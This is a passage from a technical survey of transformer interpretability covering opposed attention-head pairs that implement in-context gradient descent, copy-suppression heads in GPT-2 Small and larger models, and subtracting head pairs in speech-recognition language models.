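where x̄ is the mean of the 40 example inputs. The mean enters because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Averaging the outputs with these weights gives

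ȳ + (γ/L) Σₗ yₗ (xₗ − x̄) · x_q

The first part, ȳ, is the mean response. It is the same for every query and says nothing about β · x_q. The second part is the useful signal, but it is small because γ is small. For the negative head, γ becomes −γ, so the mean response stays the same and the signal changes sign. Subtracting one head from the other and multiplying by μ leaves

ŷ ≈ (2μγ/L) Σₗ yₗ (xₗ − x̄) · x_q

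The terms in γ² are also equal in the two heads and cancel, so the first error is of order γ³.

This formula gives the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The model uses the centred inputs xₗ − x̄, its coefficients start at zero, and its loss is half the mean squared error. A step of size η moves the coefficients to (η/L) Σₗ yₗ (xₗ − x̄), and their prediction for the query equals the pair's output when η = 2μγ. The network performs this step implicitly in a single forward pass, with its own weights fixed, so the step is separate from the gradient descent that trained the network.

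He and colleagues derived the best OV scale for a given γ:

μ ≈ 1 / (2γ (1 + (1 + σ²) d/L))

With d = 5, L = 40 and σ² = 0.1, the inner bracket is 1.1375, so γ = 0.13 gives μ = 3.4. The unrounded trained value, γ = 0.1267, gives 3.47, within 1 per cent of the trained model's 3.50. The corresponding step size is 0.879 in theory and 0.887 in the trained model. The derivation approximates the loss, but 0.879 is also the exact best step size for centred Gaussian inputs.

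### What the second head saves

A single head could use the same small QK scale, but it could not remove the mean response. To match the pair's signal at γ = 0.127, it would need μ = 7.0. The mean response has a variance of 1.1/40 = 0.0275, so multiplying it by 7 would add about 7² × 0.0275 ≈ 1.35 to the squared error, which is more than the total error from always predicting zero.

The trained single head has a QK scale four times as large. The larger scale strengthens the signal relative to the mean response, so μ can be smaller, but it also concentrates attention on fewer examples, so less of the noise averages out. According to an earlier analysis by Chen and others, the best scale for one head is 1/√d, or 0.45 here, somewhat below the trained 0.52.

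In the error curves of He and colleagues, the models with two or more heads coincide with each other and with gradient descent, and have clearly lower error than the single-head model. The approximate loss is 0.37 for the best single head and 0.22 for the pair. The value of 0.22 is slightly too low, since the exact expected error of centred gradient descent at its best step size is 0.243.

Gradient descent on the uncentred inputs does slightly better, at 0.240. The inputs have a true mean of zero, so subtracting a mean estimated from 40 examples only adds noise. Centring is therefore a side effect of using softmax heads to cancel the mean response, and it gives no advantage in this task.

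He and colleagues also compared the pair with ridge regression, which is the best possible method here when properly tuned. In the limit where d and L grow together, they proved that the error of centred gradient descent exceeds the best possible error by a factor of at most

1 + 1 / (σ² (1 + ξσ²)(1 + σ² + 1/ξ)), where ξ = d/L

For the values in the experiment, this bound is 2.09. The actual best error is about 0.11, and the pair's error is about twice that. With less noise, the pair does worse relative to the best error, and the bound grows without limit as σ² goes to zero, because forty noiseless examples determine five coefficients exactly but a single gradient step does not recover them.

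### Three forces in the gradient

To explain how training reaches the pair, He and colleagues described every head by its two numbers and approximated the loss as

σ² + (1 − Σₕ μₕωₕ)² + ((1 + σ²)/L) Σₖ (dᵏ/k!) (Σₕ μₕωₕᵏ)²

where k runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on. The square in the middle is the penalty for a prediction that is too weak or too strong. The term with k = 0 is the penalty for passing on the mean response, and it depends only on the total of the OV weights.

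That term makes the OV weights sum to zero. Its derivative is the same for every head and is zero only when the weights' total is zero, so gradient descent lowers all the μₕ by the same amount when the total is positive and raises them all by the same amount when it is negative. The effect is weak because the mean response of 40 examples is small. OV weights of 3.6 and −3.5 would raise the error by only 0.0003. With a large shared background, such as the value of 10 in the earlier example of two unbalanced heads, the weights would have to cancel much more closely.

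A different part of the gradient gives μₕ and ωₕ the same sign. While the weights are small, the change in μₕ is proportional to ωₕ and the change in ωₕ is proportional to μₕ, with the same positive factor. The sum μₕ + ωₕ therefore grows and the difference shrinks. A head that starts with μ = 0.02 and ω = −0.01 has a positive sum, so both weights are soon positive. The growth stops when Σ μₕωₕ reaches 0.879, the best step size.

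At the start of training, the pull towards a zero total is much weaker than the growth. With two heads, it is 0.055 times as strong. The pull matters more once the signal is near its target and the growth has slowed.

The zero-sum force can activate an idle head. Suppose one head has already reached the single-head solution and a second is idle, with its μ and ω both at zero. The OV weights sum to a positive number, so gradient descent pushes the idle head's μ below zero. Its ω then becomes negative too, which makes it the negative partner of the first head. In a model with more heads, once the active heads' OV weights sum to zero, nothing pushes an idle head away from zero. This fits the finding that idle heads occur in models with three or four heads but not in models with two.

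The terms with higher k make the QK scales equal in absolute value. If the OV weights sum to zero and all active heads have the same absolute scale γ, every term with even k vanishes. For odd k, the terms depend on averages of |ω|, |ω|³ and so on, weighted by |μ|. For a given average of |ω|, the average of |ω|³ is smallest when all the values of |ω| are equal. These effects are small too. With OV weights of ±3.5, changing the QK scales from ±0.125 to 0.15 and −0.10 barely changes the signal, and the k = 2 term adds only 0.0007 to the loss. This argument explains where the loss is lowest, but not how training gets there.

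### A valley with its minimum at infinity

For two heads, He and colleagues followed the whole training path under the approximate loss, starting from μ = ω = (0.001, −0.001). At first all the weights grow exponentially together. The QK scale then peaks at about 0.57, while the OV scale keeps rising. From then on, the QK scale shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and the OV scale grows in proportion to √t, where t is training time, so their product stays nearly constant. The fully trained models also showed this rise and fall of the QK scale.

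The approximate loss has no minimum. It keeps falling as γ goes to zero and μ to infinity, but very slowly. Reducing γ from its trained value of 0.127 to zero would lower the loss by only 0.0001. Even a pair with γ = 0.45, the best scale for a single head, would have a loss of 0.24. Almost all the improvement comes from having opposed heads, and the exact scale hardly matters. The values 0.13 and 3.50 partly reflect the training procedure, because the task fixes only their product, and the scale at which training stops depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps.

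A similar valley occurs in a classification problem. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) studies a single softmax head that has to separate two Gaussian classes. The head's output reduces to a linear function plus one S-shaped correction. The loss approaches its minimum along paths where the correction grows without limit but depends less and less on the input, and the linear function cancels the excess. The shape of the loss alone therefore cannot guarantee that the weights stay bounded, though Gabet and colleagues point out that such paths don't prove that training diverges.

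### What the derivation assumes

The analysis of the dynamics assumes that two numbers describe each head. In the experiments, this form appeared early in training and persisted, but the theory does not explain why the other matrix entries go to zero.

The approximate loss is accurate for long prompts and small weights. For L = 40 and d = 5, the theorem requires a QK scale of at most 0.086, which is below the trained value of 0.127. He and colleagues therefore also compared the approximate and exact losses numerically, and found close agreement when either the QK or the OV scale was small. Their proof that the loss is lowest as γ goes to zero covers only the approximate loss, and only models whose heads all have the same absolute QK scale. Their account of the final phase is heuristic because it assumes that the OV scale adjusts instantly to each new QK scale.

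The analysis of the full training path for two heads also assumes the opposition it is meant to explain, because it starts from weights that are already exact negatives of each other. He et al. proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this symmetry, but that doesn't show that training would restore the symmetry if it were disturbed.

Training from a random start could in principle end without opposed heads. Suppose both heads are positive, have the same QK scale and together act like the single-head solution. In the approximate loss, no small change to the four numbers reduces the error of 0.37 while both OV weights are positive. The heads can trade OV weight with each other without changing the error, and small changes can reduce it only once one head's OV weight falls below zero. Noise in training might move the weights that far. The experiments, in which randomly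 initialised models consistently developed opposed heads, are therefore better evidence than the proof that training finds them. The opposition also persisted for the rest of a long run, but the experiments did not add noise to test how firmly training keeps it.

### Longer prompts and other activations

He et al. trained on prompts of 40 examples and tested on prompts of 10 to 100. The softmax models kept improving as prompts got longer. Softmax divides by the number of examples automatically, so the pair computes an average at any length. The gradient-descent formula gives the trained pair an expected error of about 0.60 with 10 examples, 0.24 with 40 and 0.17 with 100. The pair's step size stays at 0.887. The best value for 100 examples would be 0.948, but using 0.887 adds only about 0.004 to the error.

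To find out whether the exponential in softmax is essential, they replaced it with other functions f and divided by the sum as before. Every version with two heads again learned a positive and a negative one. The scales differed, but the implied step size, based on the slope of f at zero, was always near 1:

| f(s) | QK scale | OV scale | Implied step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(s) | 0.127 | 3.50 | 0.887 |
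| 1 + tanh(s) | 0.150 | 3.34 | 1.004 |
| 1 + s | 0.198 | 2.22 | 0.879 |
| 1 + s/2 | 0.368 | 2.40 | 0.881 |
| (1 + s)² | 0.145 | 1.74 | 1.013 |

Even with the linear functions, which allow negative attention weights when a score is low enough, the heads still oppose each other because the constant 1 gives every example a share of attention and so passes on the mean response. In this task, cancelling that constant part takes a pair of heads, since negative individual weights are not enough.

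For the quadratic function, the model's effective step size is about 0.92, smaller than the value in the table, because the sum in the denominator is about 10 per cent larger for a typical query than the expansion assumes.

### Correlated inputs and several outputs

When the five input numbers were correlated with their neighbours, the QK circuits were still approximately opposite and the OV scales stayed about the same. However, the QK circuits were no longer multiples of the identity matrix. They were close to multiples of the inverse of a slightly adjusted covariance matrix, which rescales the gradient step to allow for the correlations. He and colleagues conjecture this form but do not prove it.

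When there were two outputs to predict, the arrangement depended on the number of heads. Of the six input entries, the first output depended on entries 1 to 4 and the second on entries 3 to 6. Four heads formed two separate pairs, one for each output, and each pair attended using only the entries relevant to its output. Two heads formed a single pair that served both outputs, using all six entries but giving slightly more weight to entries 3 and 4, which both outputs depended on.

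The model with three heads approximated two independent gradient steps without two full pairs of opposed heads. One head was positive and one negative for both outputs, while the third was negative for the first output and positive for the second. This worked because the OV weights summed to zero for each output and the irrelevant entries cancelled. As with heads that serve two hidden Markov processes at once, the cancellation is visible only when each output is examined separately.

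### Linear attention subtracts without a pair

If the attention layer omits softmax, one head is enough. In linear attention, the weight on a token is the query–key inner product, which may be negative, and the weights need not have a fixed sum. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives parameter values with which one such head carries out exactly one gradient step.

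The construction uses the same tokens, each holding x and y. The query and key matrices copy x and drop y, so the weight on example i is xᵢ · x_q. The value matrix computes the current error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, where W₀ contains the starting coefficients of the linear rule. The output matrix multiplies the result by η/N, where N is the number of examples. If W₀ is zero, the head adds

−(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ · x_q

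to the query's y entry, and reversing the sign gives the prediction. There is no mean response to cancel, because an example at right angles to the query receives a weight of zero.

von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training finds these weights. They used ten noiseless examples with ten input entries, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The trained head had the same loss as gradient descent with a tuned step size, and its predictions were nearly identical. It also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, where the step size was too large for both methods.

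Matching behaviour doesn't prove that the weights match, so they also averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. Comparing the weights directly would be misleading, because the head's output stays the same if its query–key matrix is divided by some number and its value–output matrix is multiplied by that number. Before averaging, they therefore divided the trained query–key matrix by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the trained value–output matrix by that mean. The averaged weights had the same loss as the trained and constructed weights, whereas averaging two unrelated solutions would usually give a much worse network. Gradient descent therefore finds these hand-written weights, unlike those of the parity construction.

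This direct match did not hold for every linear model. In a five-layer model with separate weights for each layer, averaging the networks raised the loss even after the same rescaling. Some single-head runs also barely improved for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped. With two heads, all ten random starts converged quickly. The construction needs only one head, so an extra head can evidently make a solution easier to find.

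Linear attention becomes less accurate when the prompt length changes, because its weights contain the fixed factor 1/N, where N is the training length. In experiments by He and colleagues, the error of a linear head trained on prompts of 40 examples started to rise beyond that length. With 100 examples, the fixed factor makes the prediction 2.5 times too large, and the expected error is about 1.7, which is worse than always predicting zero.

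### Two heads as a substitute for linear attention

von Oswald and colleagues had already derived the softmax subtraction in an appendix. They argued that a single softmax head adds an unwanted offset to the gradient step and that a second head can remove it. In their trained model with two heads, the off-diagonal entries of the two query–key matrices, scaled by each head's OV strength, were almost perfect negatives of each other. Adding the matrices left a nearly diagonal one, as the construction requires. A second head improved the loss dramatically, but the pair still did not quite match gradient descent.

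Part of the remaining gap may come from centring, which raises the error more when there are few examples. For ten noiseless Gaussian examples in ten dimensions, the best single step has an error of 0.52 with the original inputs and 0.55 with centred ones. With 40 examples in five dimensions, as in the later experiments, the difference is 0.003 and would be hard to see on a graph.

He and colleagues generalised the substitution by showing that a softmax layer with 2H heads can approximate any linear attention layer with H heads if the token vectors average to about zero. Each linear head becomes an opposed pair with a small QK scale and a correspondingly large OV scale. Two heads can reproduce a linear head exactly if, instead of applying softmax, they set negative scores to zero and do not normalise the rest, because max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s.

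Training does not always use such an identity. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) compares these designs on a task where the model must improve its decisions from rewards in the prompt. After training on 100 tasks, a linear head reached an average return of 0.290. One head with the zero-cutoff activation reached 0.112, and two reached only 0.055, even though two such heads can represent the linear head exactly. A second head raised the softmax models' return slightly, from 0.076 to 0.104, and more training tasks then helped little. Opposed heads emerge reliably in regression, but they may be much harder for training to find in a related problem.

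*ZeroS* (2026) instead builds the subtraction into a single head. It subtracts the uniform weight 1/t from each softmax weight, where t is the number of tokens, so that the weights sum to zero. For small scores, each regression example then has weight γ (xₗ − x̄) · x_q / L, the same pattern the opposed pair produces. One such head should therefore be enough for the regression task.

### When the prompt is very long

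The advantage of the pair depends on the length of the prompt. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, studied what happens as the number of tokens goes to infinity. If the tokens are independent and Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ, a single softmax head with query, key and value matrices Q, K and V turns a query z into

V m + V Γ KᵀQ z

This is linear in z for any QK scale. If the mean is zero, the constant part disappears, so there is nothing to cancel. Boursier and Boyer also proved that the training dynamics approach those of the infinite-prompt model as prompts get longer, so results about linear attention can carry over to softmax.

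In the regression task, the difference between a single head and a pair fades quickly as the number of examples grows. At 400 examples, the approximate loss is 0.136 for the best single head and 0.114 for a pair, and unavoidable noise accounts for 0.1 of each. With more examples, the single head's remaining error approaches e (about 2.7) times the pair's, but both go to zero. He et al. describe the single head as a kernel method that averages over similar examples, and the pair as a method that fits a linear rule. That distinction is useful at 40 examples, but with Gaussian inputs the single head also becomes linear as examples are added.

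With other inputs, one head may remain insufficient at any prompt length. Gabet and colleagues studied a model that must remove noise from a query, using tokens drawn from several Gaussian clusters. The model has to judge which cluster the query came from and shrink the query towards it. In the infinite-prompt limit, a softmax head produces both a linear term and a choice between clusters, but the same matrices determine both, so it generally cannot set each correctly. Two softmax heads reproduce the best possible answer exactly. Linear attention cannot come close with any number of heads, because it combines the clusters in the same proportions for every query.

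## GPT-2 Small: a head that suppresses copied tokens

Heads in the toy models so far opposed each other because researchers chose tasks that call for subtraction, but models trained on ordinary text also contain heads that subtract. The best-studied one is in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. This head reduces how strongly the model predicts a word that earlier layers have copied from the text. The subtraction comes from the head's OV circuit, not its attention weights.

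### Heads that lower the right answer

Researchers first noticed such heads on narrow tasks, where they seemed to hurt performance. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small solves the indirect-object task, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once, such as "Mary". Heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Negative name movers write in the opposite direction and make the model less confident in the right answer. The paper speculates that this is a hedge against the high loss from a confident wrong prediction.

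In the same year, Anthropic researchers found a similar pattern while studying induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "Barack Obama … Barack", an induction head attends to "Obama" and raises its logit, while anti-induction heads attend to the same token and lower it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in the larger GPT-2 Medium that lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to.

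In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained both kinds of head with one mechanism. They studied the strongest negative head in GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text, where the copied word is often wrong and lowering its probability improves the prediction.

### How the head works

The head is L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), the second-to-last layer. The sentence "All's fair in love and war" illustrates its three steps. At "and", earlier layers copy "love" from the context, so the residual stream contains a prediction that "love" comes next. L10H7 computes its query from this stream, and the query matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then turns "love" into a vector that lowers the logit of "love". In a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that without L10H7 the model completes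 the phrase as "love and love".

Suppose the logits are 3 for "love" and 2 for "war" before the head acts, so "war" is 0.37 times as likely as "love". Suppose also that full attention to "love" would lower its logit by 5. With an attention weight of 0.4, the head lowers it by 2, to 1, and "war" becomes 2.7 times as likely as "love".

If an earlier head copies "love" with attention weight P and L10H7 suppresses it with weight Q, then "love" affects its own logit roughly in proportion to P − λQ, where λ is the relative strength of the suppression. This resembles the effective weight of an opposed pair, except that Q depends partly on the copying head's output, because L10H7 is in a later layer. The stronger the copied prediction, the more L10H7 attends to the token. L10H7 subtracts only when there is a copied prediction to reduce, whereas the cancelling head in the skip-trigram algorithm subtracts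 by default and stops when a condition holds.

This mechanism explains the earlier observations without any task-specific behavior. When name movers predict "Mary", L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. It does the same to "Obama" when induction heads predict that token. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads that suppressed the right answer in both, stronger suppression in one task generally went with stronger suppression in the other.

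### Evidence from the weights

McDougall and colleagues tested the OV circuit by calculating what the head would add to every logit if it attended only to one token. They represented each token by the output of the model's first feedforward layer. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. By chance, this would happen for about one token in 5,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their". On real text, when the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2 per cent of cases.

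The most suppressed token is often closely related to the attended one. After "America's private prisons … the biggest private", the head attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison". It also suppresses variants that differ in capitalisation or verb form, more strongly than the similarity of their vectors would suggest.

To test the QK circuit, they used the direction in the residual stream that predicts a given token as the query, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The token's own key had the highest score in 95.7 per cent of cases. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so a head that matched identical tokens might also pass this test. But when they built the query from the token's ordinary representation instead, the match was much weaker. The head therefore attends to the token the model is predicting, not to copies of the token at the current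 position.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses a separate method to infer a head's function from its weights. The method also classifies the two negative name movers of GPT-2 Small as heads that suppress names, but it finds many other relations in the same heads, so they may do more than copy suppression.

### How much of the effect copy suppression explains

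The head's weights show that it can suppress copied tokens, but not how much of its work on real text consists of doing so. McDougall and colleagues measured this by ablation, which means removing part of a network and observing what changes. Replacing the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average raised the model's loss by about 0.01 nats, from about 3.03. They then sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80 per cent of the sample, the head attended to a token that the model was predicting and lowered that token's logit. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", it lowered the logit of "Adobe", the model's mistaken candidate for the next word, which was "passwords".

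Their main test removed everything except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's contributions only from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model predicted most strongly there, and replaced the rest with averages. From each contribution they kept only the part that lowered the logit of its own token. They measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, and compared this with the shift from averaging away the whole head:

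share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the head averaged away)

The filter, which restricts both the source tokens and the output direction, preserved 76.9 per cent of the effect. Restricting only the source tokens preserved 95.2 per cent, and restricting only the output direction preserved 81.1 per cent, so most of what the filter loses is output in other directions.

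Copy suppression explains 82 per cent of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45 per cent when measured by the absolute change on each prediction. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable, even when one of them is the correct answer. The head also makes almost as many predictions worse as better, and its overall benefit is the difference between the gains and the losses. The filter is fairly lenient because it preserves more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though less than it preserves for L10H7.

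The query is the least understood part of the mechanism. When McDougall and colleagues let the attention score for each token depend only on how strongly the stream predicted that token, they recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect. Including related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61 per cent. The stream must therefore contain other information that helps direct the head's attention, which they could not identify. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that they had long been convinced the predicted-token direction was the main input, until this experiment showed otherwise.

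### Less confident predictions

Most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads it out. McDougall and colleagues also measured overconfidence by comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often it was right. L10H7 reduced overconfidence more than any other head, while most heads increased it. (The paper also states that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this measurement and is probably a slip.)

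Lower confidence can reduce cross-entropy loss. Raising a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by 0.009 nats if the token is correct. If it is wrong, the probability left for all other tokens shrinks tenfold, which raises the loss by 2.3 nats. The increase therefore reduces the average loss only if the model is wrong in fewer than about 4 cases in 1,000. Better calibration could be why such heads form, but it could equally be a by-product of removing bad copies, because a model that copies too readily is also overconfident.

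### Self-repair

When researchers remove an important component, later parts of the network sometimes compensate within the same forward pass, which is known as self-repair. Copy suppression produces this effect without any component taking over the copying. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressing head subtracts 1, for a total of 2. If researchers remove the copying head, the suppressing head has no copied prediction to match, so it no longer attends to "Mary" and subtracts nothing. The logit therefore falls by 2, to 0, instead of by 3, to −1.

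McDougall and colleagues removed GPT-2 Small's three name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution to the right answer changed. The two main negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39 per cent of the total compensation. Much of the rest came from backup heads. Unlike the negative heads, backup heads copy names, but they attend to them less while the name movers are active, so they copy more when the name movers are removed.

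Negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 is ablated, L11H10 suppresses more, because L10H7 has not already lowered the prediction. Ablating one head can therefore understate its effect in the intact model.

### Larger models suppress less

In a later version of the paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in the Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They found copy-suppressing heads with much smaller direct effects, and suggested that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them. On indirect objects, the Llama-2 heads did not divide into positive and negative groups.

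*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured this trend in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. It used the margin between two logits, that of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. In the 410-million-parameter model, the suppressing heads reduced this margin by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its final size. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they reduced it by 0.2 logits, about 5 per cent.

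A model with less suppression can compensate less when copying heads fail, because it has less suppression to lift. Gupta and colleagues removed copying heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the margin. The smallest model's margin rose by about 0.05, while the largest model's fell by 0.38. They found a similar difference when they damaged the copying heads by storing their weights at 4-bit precision, so compression that looks harmless in a small model may hurt a large one.

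The decline with size is uneven. In a separate test that removed about 0.8 logits, reduced suppression restored 73 per cent of the loss in the smallest model and almost nothing in the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, where other heads compensated instead. Gupta and colleagues also counted only two suppressing heads in each model, so they would miss some of the suppression if larger models spread it over more heads, as McDougall and colleagues suspect.

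### Suppressing Y or representing "not Y"

Suppression seems a natural way to handle negation. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals and suppress amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes suitable answers such as mammals. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but more evidence for the second.

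In these models, early attention layers move information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Attention around layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers then moves the combined meaning to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues identified the tokens that this attention output raised and lowered most. It raised "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". At least one strongly raised token fitted "not Y" in more than 80 per cent of examples, and at least one strongly lowered token was related to Y in just over 30 per cent. Another language model judged the matches, and an example counted if there was a match in any of several layers. The percentages therefore measure how often each pattern appears, not how much it contributes to the answer.

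Some later attention heads push Llama-3.1-8B away from the correct answer to negated questions. The model preferred the correct answer to only 50.5 per cent of these questions, compared with 95.2 per cent of the positive ones. When Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers to the first and current tokens, so that these layers could not bring in information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated questions rose to 67.8 per cent. The late heads promote words associated with Y, such as "frog" for "amphibian", despite the "not". L10H7 suppresses a copied prediction, but these heads strengthen an association that should have been reversed, so a head's late position does not show whether it suppresses or promotes.

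### A forbidden word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, which the instruction forbade. The model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of samples when that word had been unlikely without the instruction, and in 44 per cent when it had been very likely.

For the likely words, attention in the last layer pushed against the forbidden word and the feedforward network pushed towards it:

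| Outcome | Attention (logits) | Feedforward network (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Model used the word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

The attention push was only 0.4 logits stronger when the model complied, compared with a difference of 2.8 for the feedforward network. Rana also replaced activations at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, with those from a run without the instruction. Replacing the whole residual stream changed the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38 on average, while replacing only the attention output changed it by at most 0.10.

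Copy suppression could produce some of the attention push without any representation of the prohibition. The original questions never contain the answer, but the instruction does. A head like L10H7 would therefore attend to "Paris" in the context and lower its logit when the model was already predicting it, even if the instruction said to use the word. Rana compared prompts with and without the prohibition, so the measurements cannot separate copy suppression from a response to the prohibition itself. A prompt that mentions "Paris" without forbidding it would be a useful control. The measurements also add together all the heads in a layer, so a small negative total could be the sum of strong suppression in one head and copying in others.

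### Why training produces these heads

All these models learned mainly by predicting text, and no one designed their heads to subtract. Ordinary training therefore produces suppressing heads from random starts in several model families, which the toy tasks could not show. But the finished models don't show why the heads formed, because a head can take on its current role after it first appears.

McDougall and colleagues proposed three explanations. The heads might reduce overconfidence, correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or counteract a side effect of using the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, which makes a model more likely to repeat the current token. The third cannot be the whole explanation, since Pythia models, which use separate matrices, also have such heads, though weaker ones. The exceptions for function words fit all three explanations.

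They suggested examining models saved during training to see whether suppression develops along with copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this for three Pythia models on indirect objects. Early in training, all three preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The 160-million-parameter model chose correctly in only 32 per cent of prompts after 2,000 steps, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. At that point, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name. The head that would later lower its logit was almost inactive:

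| Training step | Attention to the repeated name's second mention | Direct effect on that name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.85 | −1.3 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.93 | −6.2 |

This head helps directly on the same task by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas L10H7 lowers the correct name's. To test the head's importance, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only its weights in the early model with their final values. Across the three models, this closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap between the early and final logit differences.

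The order fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin point out that a suppressing head may become useful only once another part of the model promotes the repeated name, or that the training data may determine the order. In four Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that suppression broadly rose and fell with how far the middle layers overshot the final preference for the correct name. This too is only an association, and the overshoot disappears if one compares the correct name with the average of all other tokens rather than the repeated name.

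To establish the cause, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it. In the transplant experiment, Dahiya and Blondin ran the early model with its new head but did not train it further. Their result shows that the mature weights already work in the early network, but it does not show that gradient descent would have kept them there.

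## A speech recogniser in which pairs of heads act as a difference

In GPT-2 Small, the suppressing head is in a later layer than most of the heads it corrects, so it can use their predictions as input. Two heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so the pair can act as a difference only if training has given them opposed outputs, as in the regression models. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, looked for such pairs in three language models that transcribe speech and found one in each.

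### Keeping track of the audio

The system follows SLAM-ASR, a design that Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity*. A speech encoder turns a recording into a series of vectors, and a small network called the projector converts these into vectors that a language model can read in place of text tokens. The language model writes the transcript one token at a time. Training changes only the projector.

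Fedorchenko and Alumäe used the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 2-2B and Ministral 3-3B. They trained three projectors for each language model. The projector's output vectors, called speech embeddings, each cover a tenth of a second, so a word usually spans several of them. The word error rate (wrong, missing and inserted words as a share of the words in the correct transcript) was between 3 and 4 per cent for all three models.

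Nothing in the input marks where one word ends and the next begins, so the language model has to keep track of its place in the recording. The sound of the word it has just written marks that place, and the sound that follows determines what it should write next. Attention to that next sound comes largely from induction heads, which continue repeated sequences in text. Here the speech serves as the earlier copy of the transcript. When Fedorchenko and Alumäe blocked the ten strongest induction heads from attending to the speech, the error rate rose to 7–8 per cent in Llama, 23–54 in Gemma and 4–6 in Ministral. Blocking random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

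The opposed pairs attend to the sound of the word just written. Some induction circuits use what *induction heads illustrated* calls pointer arithmetic, in which the model passes on the position of an earlier copy of the current token so that a later head can attend to the next position. The pairs might supply such a position, but Fedorchenko and Alumäe did not test this.

### From opposite outputs to a difference of attention maps

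To find a pair, they first chose the head most important for recognition, measured by how much the loss rose when they blocked its attention to the speech. They then took the head in the same layer whose output pointed most nearly in the opposite direction. The pair qualified if both heads placed at least half their attention on the speech on average, and if the second head was far more opposed to the first than any other head in the layer.

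All three models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values but have their own queries and output matrices. The search covered the whole layer, but in every model the two heads were in the same group. They therefore use the same value vectors and differ only in their attention weights and output matrices.

Opposite outputs alone do not make a subtraction. Suppose two heads have the same output matrix, and one attends to a position with the value v while the other attends to a position with the value −v. Their outputs are opposite, but their attention patterns add. For the patterns to subtract, the second head has to reverse the value at each position. If W₁ and W₂ are the output matrices, this means

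W₂vⱼ ≈ −λW₁vⱼ

for every speech position j, with the same positive number λ. Fedorchenko and Alumäe chose the λ that fitted best, by least squares, over all the speech positions in their test recordings. The pair then adds approximately

W₁ Σⱼ (A₁ⱼ − λA₂ⱼ) vⱼ

to the stream, where A₁ and A₂ are the two heads' attention weights. This is the effective weight aP − bQ with a = 1 and b = λ. Differential Transformer builds the same formula into each head and learns λ directly, whereas here λ follows from the output matrices.

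As with any opposed pair, the entries of A₁ − λA₂ can be negative. Over all positions, each row of a perfectly opposed pair would sum to 1 − λ. But the formula covers only the speech, and each head also attends to the prompt and the transcript so far, so the sum over the speech depends on how much attention each head gives it. With λ = 0.8, the row sums to 0.32 if the first head gives the speech 0.8 of its attention and the second gives it 0.6, and to −0.04 if those shares are swapped.

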